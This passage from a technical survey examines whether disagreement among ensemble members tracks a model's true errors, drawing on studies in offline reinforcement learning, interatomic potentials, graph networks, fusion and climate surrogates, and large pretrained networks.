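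The last two measures also respond to disagreement, but they depend heavily on the predicted noise. When two normal distributions have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and their means differ by $d$, the divergence between them is $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$. A difference of 0.01 with a noise variance of 0.0001 gives 0.5 nats, while a difference ten times larger with a noise variance of 0.04 gives only 0.125. If a network's predicted noise grows with its error, dividing by the noise variance can cancel the signal from disagreement. Mutual information also compares disagreement with the predicted noise, so it might have the same weakness in dynamics models, but Lu and colleagues didn't test it.

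They also tested whether each measure detects large errors or only distance from the recordings. With probability 0.90, the largest difference between members was greater for a transition with an error in the top 10% than for one with a smaller error. The probability was 0.77 when comparing the 10% of transitions furthest from any recorded one with the rest. This supports the epistemic reading, because a model can be accurate in an unfamiliar state if the same physics applies there, and a good measure should be low in that case.

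Detecting the worst errors is harder than these probabilities suggest. For the largest 1% of errors, the probability was 0.93, but the average precision was only 0.26. This means that, averaged over possible thresholds, about a quarter of the transitions above the threshold were among the worst 1%. An agent that rejected every transition above the threshold would therefore discard many accurate predictions.

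### Disagreement about which policy is better

Koul and colleagues tested whether an ensemble is less confident when its answer is wrong. In their benchmark, the ensemble predicts which of two policies will earn more reward over 10 to 50 steps from given starting states. They trained 100 networks with bootstrap resampling and different initial weights, had each one simulate both policies, and took a vote. They used the size of the majority as the ensemble's confidence. They also built an ensemble with randomized prior functions, which add the output of a fixed random network to each member's output.

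Their score measures the error rate among the answers that remain after the least confident ones are dropped, averaged over how many are kept. Lower is better:

| Simulated robot | Error rate of all answers | Score without random priors | Score with random priors | Score if every answer had equal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.374 | 0.219 | 0.236 | 0.187 |
| Hopper | 0.268 | 0.141 | 0.145 | 0.134 |
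| Walker2d | 0.159 | 0.068 | 0.057 | 0.080 |

Koul and colleagues conclude that random priors made no significant difference, but their 95% intervals suggest a difference for two of the robots. The priors made the score worse on HalfCheetah ($0.219\pm0.005$ versus $0.236\pm0.005$) and better on Walker2d ($0.068\pm0.001$ versus $0.057\pm0.001$).

The last column, which follows from the definition of the score, shows why the HalfCheetah result is hard to interpret. The calculation sets the error rate to zero when no answers are kept, then uses a straight line from there to the first result that the confidence values allow. If every answer had the same confidence, the line would run to the error rate for all answers, and the score would be half that rate. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, these uninformative confidence values would score better than both ensembles.

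This affects the comparison because the score is biased towards ensembles that are often unanimous. Without random priors, all 100 members usually agreed on more than half the questions. The priors produced a wider range of confidence values, which shortens the straight line and can worsen the score even if the confidence is no less accurate. This may explain some of the apparent harm on HalfCheetah. The priors improved the score on Walker2d despite this effect, so that result is better evidence that they added useful disagreement there.

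Even when all the members agreed, they were often wrong about long plans. On HalfCheetah, the error rate of the vote rose from 19% for plans of 10 steps to 43% for plans of 50 steps, which is not far from guessing. Increasing the ensemble from 10 to 100 members barely changed the error rates on any of the three robots, so the members must share most of the remaining errors.

### Why high reward is not a test of disagreement

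Koul and colleagues note that earlier work on offline systems measured only task performance, so it is unclear how well those systems capture uncertainty. Reward also depends on the accuracy of the average prediction, the search for plans and the length of the simulated runs. In an online task, an agent may even benefit from a bad uncertainty estimate if the error leads it to try something that yields useful data.

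Kaur (2025), in *Entropy-Regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, compared ways of training the five members inside PETS. Most of the alternatives to a deep ensemble add a term that pushes the members apart during training. The average rewards per episode for three of the six methods were:

| Training method | Pole on a cart | Pushing an object | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
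| Deep ensemble | 195.7 | −69.0 | 5,394 |
| Stein variational gradient descent | 197.3 | −53.3 | 3,600 |
| Kaur's method | 196.9 | −49.5 | 6,185 |

All five alternatives beat the deep ensemble at pushing, but four of the five did worse on HalfCheetah. Each figure is an average of only two or three runs, and the deep ensemble's HalfCheetah result has a reported spread of ±1,441. Kaur measured disagreement for the image classifiers but only reward for the dynamics models, so a method might have scored well because its disagreement was better or just because its predictions were more accurate.

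Papers on offline systems that use disagreement in very different ways also report high rewards on D4RL. Jeong and colleagues use the spread of an ensemble to estimate future reward cautiously, and report results 116% better than MOPO, which penalizes the largest predicted noise. Benechehab and colleagues report better results from a single well-calibrated network, which has no members to disagree, than from ensembles. Lu and colleagues searched for the best settings on 12 datasets, and the best settings they found used the largest predicted noise as the penalty three times and never used the largest difference between members.

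Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, remove the penalty for disagreement. They treat the members as candidate models of the world, weight them equally at first, and draw one to simulate each transition. During training, they give more weight to members whose predictions fit the agent's current estimates of future reward. A member whose inconsistency with those estimates is $F$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{-\beta F}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly $F$ affects the weight. With $\beta=5$, two members with scores of 0.1 and 0.5 would get 88% and 12% of the weight.

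A separate constraint keeps the policy from changing too quickly, and Lin and colleagues report that the whole system outperforms leading alternatives. They call the weights a posterior, but the score measures how well a member's prediction agrees with the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong, rather than with a recorded next state. If all the members share a mistake, no choice of weights can correct it. The high reward shows that an agent can do well without penalizing disagreement, but it doesn't establish that the weighted ensemble has the right amount of uncertainty.

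### Why a penalty needs the right ranking before the right size

MOPO and similar systems train a policy on a reduced reward,

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $u$ is the measure of uncertainty and $\lambda$ is a weight that the user chooses. The theory behind MOPO guarantees that the policy will earn at least its predicted total if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the model's error on future reward. Nobody can compute that effect without knowing the true environment, so disagreement or predicted noise takes its place.

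Suppose an agent has three plans:

| Plan | Predicted reward | True reward | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat recorded behaviour | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Make a small change | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Try something very different | 14 | 4 | 5 |

Any weight $\lambda$ between 1 and 5 makes the agent choose the small change, which is the best plan. With a smaller weight it chooses the very different plan, and with a larger one it repeats recorded behaviour. If every disagreement were ten times smaller, weights between 10 and 50 would work. Getting every disagreement wrong by the same factor is therefore harmless if the user can find the right weight. But if the disagreements of the small change and the very different plan were swapped, no positive weight would make the agent choose the best plan. It would choose the very different plan at weights below 9 and repeat recorded behaviour at larger ones.

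Ranking single transitions correctly isn't always enough, because penalties add up over the steps of a plan. Suppose one plan has ten steps with a standard deviation of 0.2 each, and another has one step with a standard deviation of 1 and nine with zero. The first plan has the larger total penalty if $u$ is the standard deviation (2 against 1), but the smaller one if $u$ is the variance (0.4 against 1). Lu and colleagues found that the variance never performed well on Hopper but improved results on HalfCheetah, although the two measures rank transitions almost identically.

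Jeong and colleagues' system depends on the size of the ensemble's variances in a different way. It estimates future reward several times, using the model for a different number of steps each time, and weights each estimate by one over its variance. For example, estimates of 10 and 14 with variances of 1 and 4 get weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The combined estimate is 10.8, with a standard deviation of 0.89. Subtracting two standard deviations gives a cautious value of 9.0. If the variances were all 100 times too small, the weights and the combined estimate would stay the same, but the cautious value would rise to 10.6, only 0.2 below the combined estimate.

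The right weight also varies between datasets. On Hopper, Lu and colleagues' search selected the ensemble's standard deviation for both the random and the medium-quality datasets, with similar numbers of members and similar plan lengths. But it selected a weight of 4.46 for the random dataset and 37.28 for the medium one. Other values may also work well, but an eightfold difference for the same robot suggests that one unit of standard deviation doesn't correspond to a fixed loss of reward.

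Some measures of disagreement also depend on the number of members. If members' predictions of one quantity follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is 2.3 standard deviations with five members and 3.7 with 20. A penalty that uses the largest difference would grow by about 60% even if the underlying uncertainty stayed the same. Lu and colleagues found that the ensemble's standard deviation changed much less with the number of members.

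On a benchmark, researchers can tune the weight by running candidate policies in the simulator, and Benechehab and colleagues note that current offline algorithms are still allowed a limited number of these tests. Someone who has only recordings from a real robot can check the ranking and the size of the disagreement on held-out transitions. But those transitions come from the same behaviour as the training data, and on HalfCheetah the ranking was clearly worse in the states that an exploiting policy reached.

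## Tests on inputs far from the training data

Outside reinforcement learning, researchers have tested ensembles on unfamiliar inputs under more controlled conditions, for example by moving an input away from the training data in small steps and computing the true answer at each step. Disagreement rose with the error in some of these tests, but in others it levelled off or fell while the error kept growing.

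### A gap between two regions of data

An unfamiliar input can lie outside the range of the training data or in a gap within it. In *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019) trained 20 networks on noisy points from the curve $y=\sin 4x$, with inputs between −1 and 0 and between 1 and 2, and compared the networks' predictions from −3 to 4. The networks disagreed most below −1 and above 2. They agreed more closely between 0 and 1, although that gap also contained no training points.

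Some of this agreement is reasonable, because data on both sides constrain a smooth curve across a gap, while beyond the edge only one side does. Suppose every member is a straight line, and the members' values at the centres of the two regions, −0.5 and 1.5, vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.07 in the middle of the gap and 0.26 at $x=4$. The members agree more in the gap than where they have data, which is correct if the true function is a straight line. But $\sin 4x$ rises to 1 inside the gap and falls to −0.76 at its far edge, and an ensemble of straight lines cannot represent this hump. Networks are much more flexible than lines, but any shared bias toward simple curves reduces their disagreement in the same way, whether or not the true function is simple.

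Madras and colleagues also estimate the disagreement from a single trained network. They look for directions in which the weights can move with almost no change in the training loss, then score an input by how much its prediction changes along them. In the linear model with two weights, the only such direction is $w_2$. The prediction at the query $(0.6,0.8)$ changes by 0.8 for each unit of $w_2$, so the score is 0.8, and the ensemble's standard deviation there is 0.8 times the scale of the starting weights. The match is looser for real networks, where the correlation between the score and the standard deviation of a 20-member ensemble ranged from 0.50 to 0.87 on four small datasets. This suggests that disagreement largely reflects how much a prediction depends on weight directions that the training loss leaves free. Disagreement can be low in a gap in the training data if the architecture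 makes predictions there depend mostly on weights that the data fix.

Networks don't always agree too closely in gaps, as Wilson and Izmailov's one-dimensional test showed.

### Compressed and stretched crystals

Chemists use networks called interatomic potentials to compute the energy of an arrangement of atoms, because the quantum-mechanical calculation they imitate is very slow. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, trained such networks on carbon. Their dataset has 4,788 arrangements of diamond, graphite and graphene (a single or double sheet of carbon atoms), and they used 90% of it for training. They built four ensembles of 100 members each, which made these typical errors on the remaining 10%:

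| Ensemble | What differs between members | Energy error (meV per atom) | Force error (meV per ångström) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Resampled training data | 9.2 | 3.4 |
| Random initialization | Starting weights | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Dropout | Which units of one network are switched off | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Snapshots | When in one training run the copy was saved | 7.2 | 5.5 |

On these familiar arrangements, the spread and the error were of similar size overall. The correlation between them was strongest for the bootstrap ensemble and generally weak for the others. The bootstrap ensemble's spread was often too small, especially for forces. Kurniawan and colleagues think this is because many of the arrangements come from successive moments of the same simulation. A resample that leaves one out probably still contains others that are nearly identical, so the members' datasets differ less than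 they appear to.

The researchers shortened and lengthened the distance between atoms by up to 10% and compared the predicted energy with the true energy, calculated using quantum mechanics. A 10% reduction shrinks diamond's volume by 27%. Near the normal spacing, the true energies of graphene and graphite lay within one standard deviation of the average prediction. Further out, the error grew faster than the spread of the predictions. The results for diamond were much worse, with most true energies more than one standard deviation from the average prediction. When the researchers stretched the diamond crystal, the predicted energy levelled off while the true energy kept rising.

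The spread increased at first as a crystal left the range of the training data, though more slowly than the error. It then levelled off or fell while the predictions kept getting worse. This happened with all four ensembles and all three materials, although for graphene and graphite only after the researchers extended the changes in spacing to 20%.

A correct band of one standard deviation misses the true value about a third of the time, so a miss isn't alarming by itself. A spread that falls as the error rises is a more serious failure. Multiplying every spread by the same number can correct a band that is too narrow everywhere, but it can't make the spread rise with the error. The ensemble's predictions can also have the same spread for a crystal under extreme compression as for one under mild compression, so the spread doesn't indicate how far an input is from the training data.

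The training data help explain why diamond did worst. They include graphene stretched or compressed by up to 3%, but the diamond arrangements came only from simulations of atoms moving with heat. When Kurniawan and colleagues mapped the surroundings of each atom, those in the test diamonds hardly overlapped with those in the training diamonds.

In the same test, an ensemble of SchNet graph neural networks, trained on the same data to similar accuracy, was also too confident outside the training range. In some cases its spread levelled off too. The problem therefore isn't specific to one architecture, although both tests used the same carbon data.

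### Saturated units and shared defaults

The carbon networks other than SchNet use the hyperbolic tangent as their activation function, the operation each unit applies to its input. This function approaches 1 for large positive inputs and −1 for large negative ones. A unit near either limit is saturated, so moving its input further barely changes its output.

An ensemble could have two single-unit members that compute $\tanh(x)$ and $\tanh(2x)$. Their predictions differ by 0.30 at $x=0.5$ but by only 0.005 at $x=3$, even if there are no training data near either point. If the second member instead computes $1.5\tanh(2x)$, the difference approaches 0.5 as $x$ grows. Saturation can therefore make disagreement fall toward zero or level off, depending on whether the members saturate at the same value.

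Kurniawan and colleagues checked this explanation on graphene by looking at the last hidden layer of the bootstrap ensemble. At a lattice spacing of 2.0 ångströms, about 19% below normal, the units were saturated and the spread was low. At 2.3 ångströms, the units' outputs were more varied and the spread was higher. But the units were also saturated near the normal spacing, inside the training range, so the researchers conclude that saturation alone doesn't fully explain the drop.

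The result at the normal spacing is weak evidence against the explanation, because the training data would make the members agree there regardless of how their units behaved. The SchNet result is better evidence, because SchNet normally uses a smoothed rectified linear unit, which has no upper limit, and its spread still levelled off in some cases. Retraining the original networks with a different activation function would test the explanation directly. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest this but did not do it.

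They also suggest that far from the training data, the members may make similar predictions because they lack the information to produce varied ones. This could happen if the members share a default prediction. Suppose each member's prediction is a constant plus a weight times the strength of some learned pattern in the input. Training brings every constant close to the average label, say 5, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across members, while the weights have a standard deviation of 1. If the pattern has strength 2 in an input, the predictions have a standard deviation of about 2. If an unfamiliar input doesn't contain the pattern, the standard deviation is 0.1 and every member predicts about 5, even if the true value is 12. The carbon experiments don't show whether this happened.

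Raising the dropout rate above the original 10%, to force more variety among members, widened the spread for stretched diamond but hardly changed it for compressed diamond. At 80%, the network could no longer learn the task, and its predictions were nearly constant.

Members that share weights have even less freedom to disagree. Kellner and Ceriotti (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification by direct propagation of shallow ensembles*, recommend a shallow ensemble, whose members share some of their weights, for predicting the properties of molecules and materials. Because of this sharing, it needs much less computation than a deep ensemble, and they consider it a good compromise between accuracy and ease of use. But if the shared layers turn an unfamiliar molecule into nearly the same internal features as a familiar one, the separate layers can't distinguish the two, and the members will disagree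 about as little on the unfamiliar molecule as on the familiar one.

### Smoothing in graph neural networks

At each layer of most graph neural networks, a node combines its own features with those of its neighbours, so linked nodes tend to get similar predictions. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* shows how this limits disagreement among ensemble members.

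Define the roughness of a set of predictions as the sum of the squared differences between linked nodes. If every member fits the labelled nodes exactly, then

$$V\le\frac{\rho-\mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda},$$

where $V$ is the members' variance summed over all nodes, $\rho$ is an upper limit on their average roughness, and $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the lowest roughness that any predictions can have while still fitting the labels. The number $\lambda$ depends only on the graph and on which nodes have labels, and is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the labelled ones.

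In a row of three nodes with labels 0 and 2 at the ends, a member that predicts $m$ for the middle node has roughness $m^2+(2-m)^2=2+2(m-1)^2$, which has its minimum of 2 at $m=1$. Here $\lambda=2$. If the members' average roughness is 2.5, their variance at the middle node can be at most 0.25, and if it is 10, the limit is 4. With nine unlabelled nodes between the ends, $\lambda$ drops to about 0.098. An average roughness 0.5 above the minimum, as in the first case, then allows a total variance of 5.1, or 0.57 per unlabelled node. Disagreement can therefore grow with distance from the labels, but how much depends on how strongly the network smooths.

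Even given the bound, low disagreement is justified if neighbouring nodes have similar values, because smoothing then represents true knowledge about the problem. If their values differ, the members will all make similar mistakes. In the regression tests, ensembling helped most on a dataset where linked nodes tend to differ, as the bound would suggest, because a network needs rougher predictions to fit such data.

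The clearest failure was on a road network, where the task was to estimate traffic speeds at places without a measurement. The researchers compared five methods by log loss and by typical error, and lower is better for both:

| Method | Log loss | Typical error in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution for every place | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
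| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the road network | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than a constant guess, but its probabilities were worse. Each network underestimated the noise, and the members disagreed too little to compensate. The Gaussian process also predicted speeds more accurately than the ensemble, so its advantage doesn't come from better uncertainty estimates alone. The Bayesian network, which varies the weights around one solution, is a fairer comparison because its typical error was almost the same as the ensemble's. Its much lower log loss shows that a graph network can give useful uncertainty estimates despite its smoothing.

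To test the ensembles under distribution shift, the researchers trained them on nodes whose neighbours have few links to each other and tested them on nodes whose neighbours have many. On one dataset, the ensemble explained 36% of the variance, compared with 60% for an ensemble trained and tested on random splits. Yet ensembling raised the likelihood of the true values by less than 3% over a single network, and by less than 1% on a second dataset. Published results for image networks on familiar data show gains of about 20% from ensembling.

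The likelihood is only an indirect test of disagreement, as in the comparisons of bootstrapped ensembles. The researchers tested disagreement more directly on familiar data by leaving it out of the predicted variance while keeping the ensemble's average prediction. The log loss barely changed on two of three regression datasets.

### Tests in which disagreement rose with the error

In a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion reactor, the hot plasma can start to drift up or down, and controlling it requires an estimate of how quickly the drift will grow. A physics program can calculate this growth rate, but it takes about three minutes per plasma state. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (Kumar, Clauser and colleagues, 2026) trained an ensemble of five networks to imitate the program, using data from an existing reactor, Alcator C-Mod,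 and simulations of a newer design, SPARC.

Errors were larger where the members disagreed more. The average error was 3.1 per second in the quarter of test cases with the least disagreement and 18.3 per second in the quarter with the most. Disagreement also rose with distance from the centre of the training data (rank correlation 0.73).

Kumar and colleagues then trained a version on C-Mod alone and tested it on SPARC, using cases whose basic plasma parameters overlap with those of C-Mod. The comparison shows what happened to the same test cases when the training set did or didn't include data from the right reactor:

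| Training data | Average error (per second) | Average disagreement (per second) |
|---|---|---|
| C-Mod only | 18.7 | 24.3 |
| C-Mod and SPARC | 8.1 | 7.6 |

Without SPARC data, the error was 2.3 times as large and the disagreement 3.2 times as large. The size of the disagreement was also close to correct. If errors are normally distributed around zero, the average absolute error is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, or 19.4 for the first row and 6.1 for the second. The ensemble trained on C-Mod alone had an average error very close to this value, and the ensemble trained on both reactors was somewhat overconfident.

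The results were worse for the most extreme SPARC cases, where the plasma was unusually tall and narrow or had unusually high pressure. Intervals that should have contained 90% of the true values contained 81.4%, compared with 89.2% for C-Mod. The intervals got wider, but not enough to reach 90%.

McAfee and Barnes found a similar pattern in their El Niño forecasts. They subtracted the average warming from the inputs, so the inputs shifted only in how much ocean temperature, heat content and wind varied around the average. Disagreement and log loss began to rise around 2040 in the simulations. Both rose more for the ensembles trained on data up to 1949 or 2024 than for the one trained on data up to 2098. For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, the members' estimates of noise fell slightly as the predictions got worse.

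However, disagreement didn't show which forecasts would deteriorate most. It grew most for forecasts a few months ahead, but the relative increase in log loss was larger at five to ten months. Forecasts that started during La Niña, the cool phase of the cycle, deteriorated most, but disagreement grew by similar amounts whatever the starting phase. McAfee and Barnes conclude that disagreement can signal a harmful shift but isn't designed to predict the size of the resulting errors. They also point out that it can't detect a shift in which the same ocean conditions begin to produce a different outcome, because every member would make the same forecast as before.

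These successes don't necessarily conflict with the carbon results. The spread in carbon also rose at first, and fell only once the crystals were well outside the training range. The fusion and El Niño tests may not have gone far enough outside their training ranges for the spread to fall.

### Detecting an unfamiliar input and measuring the error

An ensemble can be good at recognizing unfamiliar inputs and still give a poor estimate of how wrong its predictions are. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, tested both abilities on the same ensemble. They trained five networks to predict air pressure and friction over the surface of a car, using only fastbacks, which have a sloping rear. They then tested the networks on notchbacks, which have a separate boot, and on estate cars. The detection score is the probability that a car with the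 new body style has a higher average disagreement than a fastback, so guessing would score 0.5:

| Body style | Detection score | Pressure error relative to fastbacks | Disagreement about pressure relative to fastbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notchback | 0.562 | 1.037 | 1.007 |
| Estate | 0.883 | 1.346 | 1.108 |

The ensemble detected estate cars fairly reliably, but its disagreement about pressure rose by only 11% when the error rose by 35%. A small rise is enough for detection if disagreement varies little among familiar inputs. For example, if it varied by about 6% from one fastback to the next, an 11% rise would put the estate car's disagreement above the fastback's in about 90% of pairs.

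The ensemble's disagreement barely distinguished notchbacks, the new body style, from fastbacks. This is a failure for recognizing new body styles, but much less of a failure for measuring epistemic uncertainty. The pressure error was less than 4% higher on notchbacks, so epistemic uncertainty was only slightly higher, and disagreement should have stayed about the same.

The disagreement was too small even for fastbacks, where intervals meant to hold 95% of the true values held 68%. Tangsali and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the spread for each predicted quantity by a fixed number between 2.6 and 3.4, which they chose using a separate set of fastbacks. The intervals then held 95.4% of the values for fastbacks and 94.7% for both of the other body styles, so in this case a correction based on familiar cars also worked on unfamiliar ones.

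This result can be consistent with the slow growth of disagreement on estate cars because coverage counts how many values fall inside the intervals and combines pressure with friction, whereas the pressure error depends heavily on the largest mistakes. Good coverage at individual points on the surface also doesn't guarantee a good estimate for the whole car. Engineers care about total drag, and the ensemble's typical error in drag rose from 5.7% for fastbacks to 9.9% for estate cars. Tangsali and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the uncertainty in drag and the actual error, and note that no measure of uncertainty can rank a bias shared by all the drag predictions.

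A correction can also look successful because its overestimates and underestimates of uncertainty cancel. Kellner and Ceriotti describe uncertainty estimates that are right on average over a dataset but wrong for parts of it. Suppose 90% of test inputs are familiar, with a typical error of 1, and 10% are unfamiliar, with a typical error of 3. An estimate of 1.34 for every input matches the root-mean-square error over the whole test set, but it is about a third too large for the familiar inputs and less than half the correct size for the unfamiliar ones.

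People who use an ensemble to decide which predictions to check with a slower calculation need the spread only to rank those predictions, but in the carbon test even the ranking failed at the extremes. A chemist who checked every crystal whose spread exceeded some threshold could miss the most compressed ones, because their spread could fall back below it. Kurniawan and colleagues recommend looking separately for parts of the input space that the training data cover poorly. This check would catch the compressed crystals, but it would also flag unfamiliar inputs on which the model is accurate. Its results also depend on how distance from the training data is measured. Kumar and colleagues warn that a distance based on a few summary parameters can miss a change that appears only in the detailed shape of the plasma.

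## Studies of large and pretrained networks

Many of the tests so far used small networks, and each ensemble member usually started from its own random weights. Ensembles now often consist of much larger networks or copies of one pretrained network. Both changes tend to make the members agree more. This is harmless if their errors shrink as fast as their disagreement, but in several experiments the errors shrank less or not at all.

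### Averages disagree less than their parts

Kirsch (2024) notes in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that averaging $M$ separately trained networks divides the variance of their predictions by $M$, so an ensemble of ensembles shows less disagreement than an ensemble of single networks.

Suppose that, on a problem with two classes, each network gives class A a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. If we sort a large number of these networks into groups and treat each group's average as one member, the mutual information splits as follows:

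| Networks per group | Variance of group averages | Mutual information between groups | Mutual information within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.087 | 0.281 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.348 |

The last two columns always add up to 0.368 nats, because grouping only moves disagreement from between the groups to within them. The data and the networks are the same in every row, but someone who saw only the averages of groups of 16 would conclude that there was almost no epistemic uncertainty.

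Kirsch demonstrated the effect with 24 image networks trained on CIFAR-10, regrouping them in steps from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, mutual information on pictures of house numbers shrank and gradually became worse at separating those pictures from familiar ones. Ensembles of random forests, each forest being an average of decision trees, behaved the same way on a simple curve.

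### Wide networks as hidden ensembles

Kirsch hypothesizes that a large network does this kind of averaging internally. Each layer adds up the outputs of many units, so a wide network may resemble the average of an ensemble, and an ensemble of wide networks may resemble an ensemble of ensembles.

To look for the effect, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and varied the width of their two hidden layers. The detection score is how often mutual information ranks a picture of clothing above a digit:

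| Width relative to the smallest | Mutual information on digits | Mutual information on clothing | Accuracy on digits | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0397 | 0.228 | 98.0% | 0.824 |
| 8 | 0.0182 | 0.162 | 98.5% | 0.842 |
| 32 | 0.0110 | 0.110 | 98.7% | 0.847 |
| 128 | 0.0096 | 0.110 | 98.5% | 0.848 |

Widening the networks cut disagreement to about a quarter of its original level on familiar images (digits) and about half on unfamiliar ones (clothing), while accuracy hardly changed. Disagreement did not get worse at telling the two kinds of image apart, and the detection score rose slightly because disagreement fell more on the digits.

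The table shows that disagreement falls as networks get wider, but it doesn't show that internal averaging is the cause. Kirsch also links the hypothesis to neural tangent kernel theory, in which infinitely wide networks supposedly all learn the same function, but they do so only if they start from the same function.

Kirsch looked for more direct evidence by trying to find the hidden ensemble in one wide network trained to classify digits. The method learns ten masks, each of which keeps some of the network's weights and removes the rest. Training rewards masks that differ from each other and still classify the training digits well. The ten resulting subnetworks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the original width. But rewarding different masks would probably produce some disagreement even if the original network didn't work as an ensemble. Kirsch accepts that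 the experiment doesn't establish the mechanism.

In pretrained image networks, Kirsch removed the step that averages over image regions and treated each region's prediction as an ensemble member's. The results were mixed. These predictions can also disagree because one region shows a dog and another shows grass, which has little to do with missing knowledge.

### Large networks with few training examples

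Epistemic uncertainty should be high when a flexible model has seen little data. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten 18-layer networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. With more than about 1,000 images, mutual information fell as they added data, as it should, but with fewer images, it rose as they added data.

Fellaji and Pennerath then varied the width and the number of training images for simpler networks with two hidden layers. On CIFAR-10, disagreement was low for the widest networks with the fewest images, where the researchers had expected it to peak. For these networks, disagreement was also worse than guessing at detecting images of house numbers, because the members agreed more on those images than on the kind of photograph they had trained on. Detection was also worse than guessing for small networks with many training images, which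 the researchers couldn't explain.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give figures for a similar test, with ten networks of about 64 million weights each:

| Share of CIFAR-10 training images | Mutual information | Mean member entropy | Mutual information as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.232 | 0.710 | 25% |
| 2% | 0.332 | 0.443 | 43% |
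| 10% | 0.152 | 0.155 | 50% |
| 100% | 0.071 | 0.048 | 59% |

Mutual information rose as the training set grew from 1% to 2% of the images, then fell. Epistemic uncertainty should make up less of the total as data accumulate, but its measured share (last column) more than doubled. With little data, most of the ensemble's measured uncertainty counted as noise, although people can label most of these photographs without difficulty.

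Short training may explain part of the hole, the low disagreement among networks trained on few images. Both research groups limited training by the number of passes through the data, so a network with 1% of the images got about 1% as many weight updates per pass. Barely trained networks often give all classes similar probabilities, which would produce high entropy and little disagreement. An experiment that kept the number of updates fixed would help separate the effect of short training from the effect of having few images.

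Fellaji and Pennerath expect the members of an ensemble to disagree more when the networks are wider, because a network with more weights can fit the data in more ways. This is also debatable, since Rügamer shows that many settings of the weights can compute the same function, so extra weights don't necessarily add different predictions. Disagreement doesn't always fall with width, either. Wimmer and colleagues found that widening small networks barely changed their disagreement on a simple problem with two input variables.

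### Whether disagreement falls faster than error

Lower disagreement among larger models is a fault only if their epistemic uncertainty hasn't fallen to match. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* found that the spread among ensemble members makes up a growing share of a member's avoidable loss as models get larger. In one model family, with ensemble members that differ only in their seeds, the spread falls in proportion to $N^{-0.162}$, where $N$ is the number of weights, and the avoidable loss remaining in the ensemble's prediction falls in proportion to $N^{-0.240}$. Making the models ten times larger therefore reduces the spread by 31% and the remaining loss by 42%.

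These figures are more reassuring than Kirsch's, because disagreement fell more slowly than the errors it failed to reveal. They depend on an estimate of how predictable text is in principle, which nobody knows exactly. The paper also tests how well disagreement ranks individual passages by avoidable loss, approximated by the distance from the prediction of a much larger reference model. Among the larger public models, disagreement ranked passages better than a single model's entropy did. This test would not detect a mistake that the reference model shares with the ensemble members.

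### Controlling for the members' own uncertainty

Members usually disagree more on unfamiliar images, but each member also becomes less certain. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether disagreement adds any information beyond the members' own uncertainty. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as $U=1-\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$, so $U$ is zero when one class has probability 1. Summing the variance split described earlier over the classes shows that an ensemble's $U$ is its members' average $U$ plus the variance between them.

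Their control compares familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members have the same average $U$. Suppose the variance is 0.02 on images that members find easy and 0.10 on images that they find hard. If 10% of familiar images and 40% of unfamiliar ones are hard, the average variance is 0.028 on familiar images and 0.052 on unfamiliar ones. But among images of equal difficulty, the variance is the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones, so it provides no information about unfamiliarity beyond what a single member's uncertainty provides.

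In ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, Abe and colleagues compared the variance on familiar and unfamiliar images with the same average $U$. It differed by only a few percentage points or by a statistically insignificant amount. In a problem where they could compute exact Bayesian inference, its variance was higher on unfamiliar inputs even after a similar control. They concluded that ensemble members are not true posterior samples and advised caution in using ensembles to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

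The control doesn't show that disagreement is unrelated to missing knowledge. When members make less confident predictions because they lack information, as in Young's collapse example, their individual uncertainty is partly epistemic, so holding it fixed removes some of the effect the test is meant to detect. The unfamiliar images also showed the same classes as the training images, so the result may not extend to new classes.

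Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer set of similar photographs. Both also improved on a single small network for largely the same images, and the correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer set. Disagreement on an image therefore partly predicts how much a larger model would help on that image, which agrees with the theory of random feature models.

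Ensembles were no more robust than single networks. Among single networks, performance on familiar images predicts performance on shifted ones, and ensembles followed the same trend. A suitable single model can therefore perform as well as an ensemble on both kinds of image. This comparison uses the ensemble's average prediction, so it doesn't test whether the spread of the members' predictions is the right size.

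### Training that rewards or penalizes disagreement

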